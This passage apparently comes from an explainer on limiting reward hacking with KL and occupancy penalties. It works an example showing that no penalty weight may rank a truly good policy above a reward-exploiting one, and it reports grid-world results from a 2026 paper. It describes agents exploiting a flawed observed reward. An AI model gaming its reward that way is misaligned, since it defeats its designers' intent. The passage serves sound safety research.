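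The two penalties are equal only because the description of outcomes ends with the text. It leaves out whether the reader follows the model's advice and what happens if they do. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ once models hold longer conversations or use tools, because the state then depends on how other people and programs respond.

### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty, which compares states instead of actions, allows more harmless new behavior but still can't distinguish good departures from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in grid worlds with three policies: a safe one, one that exploited the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It checked whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

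Suppose the safe policy earns an observed reward of 10, the good policy 14 and the exploiting policy 30, and the good and exploiting policies have divergences of 2 and 3 from the safe one. If divergence is penalized with weight λ, the scores are 10, 14 − 2λ and 30 − 3λ. The good policy scores higher than the safe one only if λ is below 2, and higher than the exploiting one only if λ is above 16, so no weight makes the good policy score highest. If the exploiting policy had a divergence of 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would. The method depends on exploits being much further from the safe policy than real improvements are.

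In two of the four environments, the paper found no suitable weight for the KL penalty in any of ten runs, with either of the two ways the policies chose actions. In the other two, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0% to 100%. The test favored the KL penalty because a suitable weight only had to exist, even if designers would have been unable to find it.

All of these experiments involved common harms. An agent that blocks a ramp or gives too little insulin lowers its average reward in almost every run, so a few training runs are enough to compare methods. A catastrophe that happened once in a million runs would have had almost no effect on the medians. The results therefore support using occupancy penalties to prevent routine exploitation of a flawed reward, but they provide no direct evidence about rare disasters.
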